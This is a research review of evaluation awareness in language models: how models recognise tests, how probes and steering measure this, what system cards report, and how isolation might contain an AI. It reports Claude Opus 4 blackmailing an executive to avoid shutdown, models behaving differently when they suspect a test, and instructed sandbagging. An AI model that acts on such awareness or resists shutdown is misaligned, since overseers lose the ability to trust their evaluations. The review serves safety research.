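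Models also judge whether a conversation is a test partly by which model took part in it. In one experiment, all six models found real coding sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like ordinary use. Which model was in the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like real sessions seemed, when ideally it would explain none. If a researcher collected real conversations from Claude and tests from GPT, a model could therefore score well just by recognising which of the two took part.

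Li and colleagues treat how well a model identifies tests when asked as an upper limit on how well it does so unprompted, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they can't check with their method.

### Counting unprompted remarks

The second measure is *verbalised evaluation awareness*, which researchers can look for without asking the model whether it is being tested. They give the model an ordinary test prompt and search its reasoning trace for remarks such as "the user might be testing my boundaries". Another model usually reads the traces because there are too many for people to read.

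The reader of the traces needs careful instructions about what to count. Abdelnabi and Salem specify that questioning the user's intent doesn't count unless the model connects it to a test or a simulation. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a graded scale, on which "this might be a test" scores lower than "this is likely a test". Studies with different instructions can therefore report different rates for the same traces.

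Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, counted two kinds of remark separately. In one, the model suspects that somebody is deliberately testing it. In the other, it notes that the prompt looks like a test question. These are some of their results for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model:

| Source of the prompts | Suspects a deliberate test | Notes a test question |
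|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.5% | 43.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| SG-Bench (harmful requests, disguised) | 29.5% | 6.0% |
| WildChat (real chats) | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The last row shows that the model suspected a deliberate test almost as often in real chats as in HarmBench. With about 200 prompts from each source, the difference could be chance. Some WildChat users were presumably testing what they could get a chatbot to say, so the model may often have been right. Even so, a report that a model suspected a test in 14% of cases means little without the rate for real conversations.

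The two measures often disagree, for several ordinary reasons. A model asked about a finished conversation can consider all of it, including its own replies, while a model in the middle of a task has seen only what came before. The question also makes the model consider something it might not have otherwise. And a model can recognise a test without writing this down. According to Li and colleagues, models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time.

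In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues studied 4,608 runs by six models browsing the web, across four benchmarks. When asked, the models classified more than half of the runs on each benchmark as tests, but on one benchmark none of them mentioned being tested unprompted.

The number of times a model says it is being tested is a lower limit on how often it recognises tests. If that number falls from one version to the next, the newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and say so less often. Researchers have tried to tell which is true by measuring models' internal activity.

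### Changing one cue at a time

Test questions differ from real chats in format, topic and tone, so a model that tells them apart might be using any of these. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Nayan et al.) separated format from purpose with 5,733 prompts. Some were tests and others were real requests, and both kinds appeared in the usual benchmark format and in casual language.

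Separating format from purpose made the task much harder. On ordinary chat transcripts, 24 of 37 open models had done better than chance, with a best AUC of 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing. After the separation, the best score was 0.622. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both were over 90% accurate on tests in benchmark format but close to 0% accurate on real requests in the same format, because they labelled almost everything in that format as a test.

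These are small models, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Li and colleagues' scores suggest that leading models do better. Among these small models, one ten times as large as another scored only about 0.07 higher. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, but letting it reason before answering did not reliably improve the score.

Other experiments keep the request the same and add a one-sentence note about the situation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) does this in English and five Indian languages. When told explicitly that the conversation was a scored safety test, models refused harmful requests 13.8 percentage points more often than when given a note describing ordinary use. They also refused harmless requests 3.9 points more often, so some of the change was general caution. To separate the effect of being tested from that of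 being watched, the experiment also includes milder notes, such as one saying that the company logs replies to improve its service.

Nayan and colleagues tried several framings of 200 harmful requests on 35 models. Without any framing, the models complied 18.0% of the time. Telling them that a grader would assess the reply reduced this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. If models behave better in tests, that would explain the first drop but not the second. Perhaps both sentences made the request seem more serious. Calling the situation hypothetical made some models comply more often, with an increase of 30 percentage points for Qwen2 7B.

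Searching for typical refusal phrases can miss differences between framings. When Nayan and colleagues searched the replies this way, only one of 140 differences was significant, compared with 21 when a language model read the same replies.

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same tasks worded as an exam and as everyday work. The exam wording lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than a thousand, with little or no consistent gain in accuracy. On code repair, it made the model more likely to use the required format but no more likely to fix the code correctly. But the exam prompts also asked the model to show its work, which would lengthen its reasoning whether or not it recognized an exam.

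*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), a single-author draft report on three experiments with 32,170 runs, tests the parts of the added note separately. The full note contained three claims: that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review the reply, and that they would compare it with the model's behaviour in deployment. On prompts about alignment, the full note raised Qwen3 235B's refusal rate by 5.4 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.7's by 6.7 points. It had no clear effect on four other models. None of the three claims had a detectable effect alone, although their separate effects added up to roughly the effect of the full note.

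Jonnalagadda also compared test prompts with real ones without adding any note. Six models had refusal rates 7.5 to 13 points higher on the test prompts, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. This doesn't show that the models recognised the tests, because people who write safety tests ask about more dangerous things than ordinary users do, and a model that did not distinguish tests from real questions would also refuse those more often.

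A model can also recognise a test without acting on it. According to Donnelly and colleagues, EvalAwareBench, which Changling Li and other researchers introduced in 2026, separately measures how recognisable a test is and how inclined a model is to act on that recognition. Nayan and colleagues compared models' scores on different measures across their own experiments. Only one of 15 correlations was significant, so a single score for evaluation awareness would hide most of the differences between measures. In that one, models that were better at recognising tests were also easier to sway with a framing.

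### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Anthropic asked the model to consider, before acting, whether the situation was a test or real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was a test.

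Claude may have behaved better because it thought it was being tested, but this comparison can't establish that, because Claude's own conclusions determined which group each run fell into. In runs where Claude was already inclined to think carefully, it might have been more likely both to notice that the plot was artificial and to reject blackmail. To show that the conclusion caused the difference, Anthropic would have had to assign it at random.

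*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) shows that it also matters what a model thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri ran Qwen3 32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they had produced the most remarks about tests. In some runs the model wrote that the user was testing its abilities, such as following instructions, and in others that the user was testing its limits, such as whether it would refuse.

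| Remark in the reasoning | Share of runs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Testing its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Testing its limits | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of some unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Some requests were more obviously harmful than others, which alone could produce this pattern. The pattern is weaker but still clear when every request counts equally: the refusal rates are 39% with no remark, 49% with a remark about abilities and 74% with a remark about limits. A model that is about to refuse may still tend to interpret the request as a test of whether it will refuse.

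Abdelnabi and Salem avoided this problem by changing the prompt. They wrote 150 pairs of harmful tasks for a model with access to a tool, such as forging a transcript for Stanford University or for "Test University". Three open models carried out the hypothetical version far more often:

| Model | Real name | Hypothetical name |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.1% | 37.5% |
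| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 12.0% | 20.8% |

Here the sign of a test made the models behave worse, though perhaps not because it suggested a test. A transcript from a university that doesn't exist can't get anybody a job, so a model might reasonably be less strict about it even if it had learned nothing about safety tests. When Abdelnabi and Salem altered the models themselves to make them more or less inclined to think about tests, behaviour also changed, but in different directions for different models.

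*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* also reports that models behave worse when a prompt looks like a test. The method rewrites test prompts to look more like ordinary use while keeping the task the same. On 371 role-playing items, this reduced deception by about 12%, and raised honesty by about 5% and refusals by about 6%. A company that had used the original prompts would have underestimated its model's honesty.

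By contrast, a large experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that models' remarks about being tested hardly affect their answers. As Jonnalagadda describes it, they ran eight open reasoning models on four benchmarks, added or deleted a sentence about being tested partway through the reasoning, and let the model continue. Adding a sentence had an effect size of at most 0.06 and deleting one at most 0.12, on a scale where 0.1 is conventionally small. In unedited runs, answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between runs with such a remark and runs without one.

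Jonnalagadda's own results support the same conclusion. In a first sample, the added note seemed to increase Qwen3's refusals more on prompts where it also made the model mention a test. This difference disappeared in a second sample of new prompts, for which the analysis was fixed in advance.

These findings are less contradictory than they look, because Knecht and colleagues changed the remark, which is only a sign that the model has recognised a test. Deleting the remark doesn't remove the prompt from which the model recognised the test. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen3's reasoning just before a remark about a test and let the model continue, it soon made the same kind of remark again in 66% of the continuations. But Aranguri and Bloom found that in Kimi K2.5, another open model, the remark itself did affect whether the model complied.

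There is good evidence that signs of a test in a prompt can change what models do, in both directions. There is much less evidence that models consistently behave better when they recognise a test, which is what safety researchers fear most. The blackmail result fits that fear best but is one of the hardest to interpret.

### What developers and outside testers have reported

Developers publish *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model. Early ones treated evaluation awareness as a curiosity. In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, while searching for a fact in a long document, wrote that somebody might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

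By late 2025, models' ability to recognise tests was affecting what Anthropic could report. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld full results from its blackmail scenario and two similar ones because the model had often said it was being tested. The tests were many variants of only three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them in many runs where it didn't say so.

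The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured both kinds of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. It uses simulated scenarios in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, explain. The institute wanted to know whether the model would sabotage safety research, and found no case of this. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gives these results:

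| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the test out of a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

When asked directly, Opus 4.6 seemed more aware of tests than Opus 4.5, although counting only unprompted remarks would have suggested it was much less aware.

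The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% probably exaggerates the improvement. A model can recognise more tests simply by answering "test" more readily, and the institute's summary doesn't give the rate of false alarms. The pairs avoid this problem because exactly one conversation in each is a test, and there the score rose only from 72% for Opus 4.5 to 80%. If the evidence in tests and in real conversations follows two bell curves of equal width, and both models wrongly suspect real conversations equally often, that gain would raise 12.5% to roughly 22%. The rest of the increase would come from a greater readiness to suspect a test.

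Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of the same model. In preliminary tests of two early versions, it found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model so often mentioned being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long to develop. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a joint summary that Apollo's testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

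Apollo saw many remarks about tests from the same model that made them in only 2.3% of the institute's runs. The two used different scenarios and possibly different early versions of the model. A rate of evaluation awareness describes a model on a particular test, so a developer that quotes a single rate without identifying the test gives incomplete information. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recommended deeper investigation of the subject in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026).

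Later cards have not shown a steady trend. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model mentioned a test in about 1% of its turns in Anthropic's main behavioural audit. Internal activity suggested that it recognised a test without saying so in another 6.5%. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more than earlier models did. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

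### Tests built from real conversations

If invented questions give themselves away, testers can use questions that real people have asked. Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI described a way to do this in 2025:

1. Take a real conversation and remove the assistant's last reply.
2. Have the new model write a reply in its place.
3. Check the new reply for lies, harmful advice or whatever else the test is about.

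The user's words are real, and nobody is waiting for the new reply, so a bad one harms no one. The new model may still detect something unusual, because another model wrote the earlier replies.

Li and colleagues checked whether replacing more of these replies would help. Six models each took about 30 conversations from every model in the group, rewrote as many as nine messages at the end, and then judged whether the results looked like tests. Which model had held the original conversation still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in the judgements, and this share did not steadily decrease as the models rewrote more. Li and colleagues suggest using conversations that models from the same family originally held. A company can do this for a new version of an old model, but not for a new family.

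The result shows that a conversation keeps traces of the model that first took part in it, which could make a test based on that conversation slightly more or less convincing. It doesn't mean that such tests are as easy to recognise as invented ones. Real chats also arouse some suspicion, so a test only has to arouse no more than they do.

Only AI companies have many recent conversations with their own models, so outside testers often have to use public collections. WildChat is a common choice, but its users were anonymous, and Donnelly and colleagues note that it may contain more toxic messages than ordinary use. A model could behave differently on WildChat messages than with people who have accounts and are trying to get work done.

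The biggest limitation is that real conversations mostly contain ordinary situations. Anthropic took 9,000 requests that its staff had made to Claude Code, its programming assistant, and reran them with Opus 4.6 to look for sabotage. It found none. If its checks would have caught every case, the model probably sabotages no more than about one such request in 3,000. But very few of those requests would have given the model a reason to sabotage anything. To see what it does when it has a reason, testers usually have to invent a situation, which the model may recognise as a test.

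## What a model's internal activity shows about recognising tests

Asking a model whether a prompt is a test introduces the idea of a test, and counting its unprompted remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognises a test without saying so. Researchers have therefore trained linear probes on models' internal activity to try to measure evaluation awareness.

### How a probe works

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. A probe searches these numbers for a pattern that differs between tests and ordinary use.

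Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs with a recipe from Hua and colleagues:

1. Take 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one contains words such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator".
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the numbers for the last token at one layer.
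3. In each pair, subtract the evaluator prompt's numbers from the real-user prompt's numbers, then average the 16 differences.
4. Divide the result by its own length, so that only a direction is left. This is called *normalising*.
5. To score a new prompt, multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in the direction and add up the products.

In symbols:

v = (1/n) Σ (a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻))

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

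score(x) = a(x) · v̂

Here a(x) is the list of numbers for prompt x, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the real-user and evaluator prompts in pair i, n is the number of pairs, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A high score means the activity resembles the activity for "real user".

Suppose the lists had only two numbers and the average difference was (3, −4). Dividing by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). A new prompt with activity (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, which looks like ordinary use, while one with activity (1, 3) scores −1.8, which looks like a test.

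Researchers usually grade probes by *AUROC*, also called AUC, which here is the share of pairs of one real prompt and one test in which the real prompt scores higher. If three real prompts score 1.6, 0.9 and −0.2, and two tests score 0.4 and −1.8, the real prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score tests higher than real prompts.

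### Early results on Llama 3.3

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama 3.3 70B. They built a probe at each of the model's 80 layers from each of six sets of training examples, 480 probes in all, and tested them on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829, but its training examples came from the same dataset.

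A probe with much simpler training did almost as well, scoring 0.816. It was trained on questions like "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" by comparing the model's activity when the answer was yes with its activity when the answer was no. On the same prompts, a rule based on length scored 0.584, one based on special characters 0.598, and random directions 0.517.

Nguyen and colleagues applied this probe to four collections of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 100%, 94%, 81% and 37% of the prompts as tests. They suggest the last collection looked more natural because its prompts are short and resemble real situations. The probe also flagged some real requests that looked like exam questions, such as one to find the least common values in a list. So the probe may have been responding partly to how a question looks.

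### Six newer models

Heidari and colleagues used six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters to test whether the probe could distinguish 100 real chats from 100 prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. At its best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 in every model, while random directions scored near 0.5.

Other layers did much worse, and in the two Olmo models several fell below 0.5. In Nemotron 49B, the last token was informative only in the earliest layers. When the researchers averaged over all tokens instead, the middle and late layers scored about 0.3, so the MASK prompts looked more like "real user" than the real chats did. Something in the activity clearly separates the two sources, but it's hard to call that recognition of a test when the difference runs in the wrong direction.

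The same models seldom said that they were being tested. Each answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 rated the outputs from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3. At least 93.9% of every model's outputs scored 0. With looser instructions, GPT-5.4 scored more than half of the fully trained Olmo models' outputs above 0, mostly because the models had reasoned about a role they had been told to play.

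The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like did not produce the most remarks about tests, which suggests that the probe does not detect whatever leads a model to make them. The correlation between probe scores and ratings stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and the mutual information was less than 0.06 bits.

The probe's correlation of 0.188 in Qwen3 32B is a little stronger than it sounds, because only about 5% of the model's outputs contained any hint of awareness. Even a probe that ranked all of these above all the others would reach a correlation of only about 0.39. Random directions are a fairer comparison. The best one reached 0.134 in Qwen3 32B, below the probe, but in four of the six models the best random direction beat the probe.

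This is consistent with the AUROCs, because they compare tests with real chats, while the correlations compare tests with one another. A probe can separate two collections of prompts without predicting which prompts in one of them will make a model suspicious.

Olmo's developers have released copies of the models from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could also look at when the distinction appears. Probes could already separate tests from real chats before *post-training*, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. The probes improved once the model had learned to imitate example answers, then changed little. The share of outputs with any hint of awareness also rose at that point, from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller Olmo and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one. A model may be able to learn the difference from ordinary web text alone, since it includes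 both exams and conversations.

### Is it only the format?

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova asked whether probes detect that somebody is testing the model or only that a question is laid out like an exam. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and the four kinds of prompt from the last section, which separate format from purpose. One probe had the standard training, on exam questions and real requests. Another learned from all four kinds. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

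| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real requests, rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe classified nearly every real request in exam format as a test. Tone wasn't responsible, because the share classified as tests remained near zero when the requests were rewritten in formal academic language without the exam layout. Length wasn't responsible either, because Devbunova had matched the exam questions and the original requests for length.

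The second probe's result suggests that purpose can also be read from activity, but the probe may have relied on another shortcut. All the casual tests were opening lines from a single collection of dialogues, so a probe could score 100% by recognising lines of dialogue. The standard probe's 0% on these lines is not much of a failure, because an opening line contains little sign that anyone is testing anything. The 94.5% is the most convincing figure in the table.

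This objection is strongest against probes trained on benchmarks and chats. Heidari and colleagues' pairs and Nguyen and colleagues' yes-or-no questions keep the task and style the same, so neither probe could have learned exam layout from its training examples. But both teams then evaluated their probes on collections where tests and real requests differ in many ways. A probe trained on matched examples can still respond to topic or layout when those also vary.

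Nayan and colleagues came closest to a fair test. They trained probes on contrasting pairs, following Nguyen and colleagues' method, and tested them on Devbunova's prompts. In ten Gemma models, the best layer scored between 0.63 and 0.75, so part of the signal seems to survive. But the average across all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60, and the best of dozens of layers will score well partly by luck.

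They also report that a probe trained on one version of some prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions, while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. But the rewrites only added the same text before or after every prompt, so whatever had distinguished tests from real requests was still there. The rewrite that caused the largest drop began by stating that the assistant was "undergoing testing", so it's not surprising that the model then labelled more of the prompts as tests.

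### Model size and layer depth

If larger models recognise tests more easily, the problem will grow as models do. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness followed a power law in a study of 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in model size multiplies evaluation awareness by the same factor.

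They measured how far a probe's AUROC was from 0.5, so a probe that ranked tests the wrong way round, at 0.3, counted as much as one at 0.7. This distance can't exceed 0.5, so no power law could continue for long. They also left Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing reports that the models had been trained on benchmark questions. The Qwen results, in an appendix, didn't follow the trend.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family, including Qwen. Depth here means how far through the model the best layer was:

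| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 33% |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 96% |
| | 3 | 0.792 | 97% |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 56% |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 2% |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 89% |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 98% |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 38% |
| | 3 | 0.694 | 43% |

As the models get larger, the scores go up and down in Qwen and fall steadily in Gemma, and one of the smallest models has the highest score. A universal power law therefore looks unlikely, at least for what these probes measure. Simple memorisation doesn't seem to explain the scores either. When Manek gave the models the first 60% of a test question, none could reproduce the rest, and the test questions were less predictable to them than similar text.

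In Qwen and Gemma, the layer where the probe works best moves from late in the smaller models to early in the largest. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, making it readable at an earlier layer. Qwen 14B has a simpler explanation. Its best layer, at a depth of 2%, is the first of 48, and the probe read the activity entering that layer. The model hasn't yet combined any words at that point, so the probe can only have detected which words the prompt contained.

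### Pushing the activity

Researchers can also push a model's activity along a probe's direction while it writes, which is called *steering*. TalkTuner does this when a user corrects an estimate. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction has some influence on what the model does.

Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards "AI evaluator". The average rating for stated awareness, on the scale from 0 to 3, rose by as much as 1.5 in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo and 0.2 in the larger one. Qwen3 32B responded erratically and sometimes returned nothing. Steering towards "real user" could hardly lower the ratings, which were already close to zero. Since the steering direction comes from prompts that mention evaluators, steering towards it may simply make the model more likely to write about evaluators.

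Abdelnabi and Salem instead trained probes on reasoning traces to separate remarks about being tested from ordinary reasoning. The probes were 92.7% to 95.4% accurate, but the task was easier because the remarks appeared in the text. They raised the share of QwQ 32B's traces that mentioned a test from 17.7% to 57.9%, or cut it to 0.8%, by editing the model's parameters along the probe's direction.

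Changing what a model does is harder than changing what it writes about tests. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probe recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The model was underperforming because it had been instructed to, so whether it thought it was being tested may not have mattered. They also steered with directions from a public catalogue of labelled features. One labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, nearly as much as the best direction in the catalogue, so successful steering doesn't prove that a direction represents what its label describes.

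Comparing a steering direction with random ones helps to rule out effects that any direction would produce. Nayan and colleagues found that steering at one layer did almost nothing. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once, its AUROC for telling tests from real chats fell from 0.676 to 0.552, and random directions of the same size had no significant effect. Harmful requests succeeded 7.5 percentage points less often when they steered the model towards "deployment" and 7.5 points more often when they steered it towards "evaluation". Safety researchers fear the opposite pattern, in which a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test than it does in real use.

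### A model whose guesses are known

All of these experiments label a prompt as a test based on where it came from, which doesn't show whether the model treated it as one. A model may treat a benchmark question as a real request, or a real chat as a test.

Donnelly and colleagues got round this by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it treats a prompt as a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. They trained it on invented documents and edited examples. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to the MMLU exam and 14.8% of its answers to real chats. Telling the model that it was not being tested reduced the figure to below 1% on every collection they tried. Telling it that it was being tested raised the figure for one set of harmful requests from 5% to 94%.

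They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activity, using three kinds of method. One was linear probes. Another was the *Jacobian Lens*, which translates activity into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The third was *Activation Oracles*, copies of a model that have learned to answer plain questions about its activity. For each kind, these are the AUROCs of the version with the best median, read just before the model began its reasoning:

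| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real chats) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Harmful requests with real or invented names | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method worked reliably on all four collections, even though these results come from the best of many versions. The BBH scores are also less impressive than they look, because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

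Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs of prompts produced a probe with a median of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Yet when Donnelly and colleagues used the probe's direction to steer the model, it worked better than any other probe's. The rate of the symbol on harmful requests rose from 5% to 41%, or fell to 0.2%. A direction can evidently control a behaviour without being what normally causes it.

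Both the methods and the experiment may be to blame for these results. Donnelly and colleagues built every method on the original model, and their training may have changed how the model represents tests. The symbol is also an imperfect record of recognition, because it rarely appeared in tasks where the model used tools, even when the model was told in the prompt that this was a test. On the other hand, the model mostly reacted to obvious signs such as exam formats, and that kind of recognition should be easier to detect than subtle suspicion.

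### Where activity and behaviour disagree

A probe often separates tests from real requests better than the model itself does when asked. When Manek had the same models classify the same prompts, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 47.5% of the time, slightly below chance, although its probe scored 0.792. Llama 3.2 1B had the best probe score but was right in 51% of its usable answers. Nayan and colleagues found no significant correlation across the models they tested between how well a probe worked and how well the model recognised tests when asked.

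A model has to represent a prompt's words and layout to reply to it, so almost any difference between two collections of prompts will be somewhere in its activity. A good probe shows that the information is available in a simple form, but this doesn't mean that the models secretly knew the answers. Only a model's behaviour can show whether it uses the information.

*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, provides the best evidence that probes can reveal something that a model's remarks don't. They studied two models trained to use type hints, which are optional notes in computer code, more often in tests. After they regenerated parts of the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test was left, the models still used type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in the other. Probes trained on material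 unrelated to code still worked on these answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly reports that steering made a specially trained model act more as it does in tests, without a matching increase in remarks about tests.

These probes did better than most of Donnelly and colleagues', probably because their task was easier. They seem to have distinguished test-like situations from ordinary ones, while Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict which individual prompts a model would treat as tests. Developers need the harder kind of prediction when they estimate how often a model silently recognises a test, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. One of Donnelly and colleagues' probes followed a recipe from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 and performed at about chance. The recipe may work better on Claude, but outsiders can't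 check without access to Claude's internal activity.

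## What questions would tell an isolated AI

The models in the last few sections had learned from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone tested them. For a much more capable AI, some researchers have considered a more cautious arrangement. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, discuss an *oracle AI*, a hypothetical AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. (The oracles in the theorems about hiding are much simpler, since all they do is compute a function.)

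*Isolation-based containment* is meant to make an AI safe by cutting its links to the outside world, except for a narrow channel for questions and answers. It mainly limits what the AI can do, but it might also keep the AI ignorant of the people questioning it. That would help if the AI were untrustworthy. An AI that wanted to mislead people could do so more easily if it knew what they believed and which answers they could check, and one that behaved well only during tests would have to know which questions were tests.

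### Can isolation keep an AI ignorant?

A short argument suggests that it can't:

1. Isolation restricts what leaves the AI and what reaches it.
2. The AI is only useful if questions reach it.
3. Questions carry information about the people who ask them.
4. So isolation can't keep a capable AI ignorant of those people.

Isolation does restrict what reaches an AI, but only from the moment it starts. It doesn't remove anything the AI learned in training.

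An isolated AI still has to receive questions, but they needn't be about people. Someone can ask for the factors of a large number without mentioning anybody. But answering social questions requires information about people. A city that wants to know why its teenagers skip school has to describe its teenagers and its schools.

Nearly all real questions carry some information about the asker. But if someone picks a question by rolling a die, the choice carries none, and the random arithmetic in the discrete logarithm example completely hides the asker's number.

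The weakest part of the argument is the jump to its conclusion. An AI that learns that the asker writes in English still knows almost nothing else about them. The conclusion assumes that a capable enough AI could work out most of the rest from very little evidence, and the best-known case for that assumption is a short story.

### A message from the stars

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern that people can read as binary digits. The flickering stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. The bits seem to form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. By comparing the three pictures, physicists work out much of the physics of the senders' world, which has five dimensions of space.

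Thousands of years later, the pictures show the aliens moving objects around and making signs with their tentacles, apparently to teach the humans the word "rock". The humans conclude that the aliens have badly underestimated them and so can't be very bright. The humans in the story stand for an isolated AI, and the aliens for the people who built it. Half a billion years of human history pass in about three days of the aliens' time.

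Yudkowsky argues that people extract only a tiny part of the information in what they observe. He claims that an ideal reasoner would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, after seeing three webcam frames of a falling apple.

He accepts that there are limits. On average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Repeated bits add nothing, and a bit unrelated to a fact reveals nothing about it. But he thinks these limits are far above anything people are used to. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out one person on Earth, and the first picture contained more than four million bits, although many were redundant.

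### Evidence that never arrives

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal objects that reasoning can't replace an observation nobody has made. Three frames of video show an apple speeding up as it moves down, but an apple in an accelerating rocket would look the same. To learn that gravity is a pull between masses, a reasoner needs to see something that would look different if it weren't, and the video shows nothing like that. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, which no webcam could detect. A longer video of the same fall wouldn't help much either.

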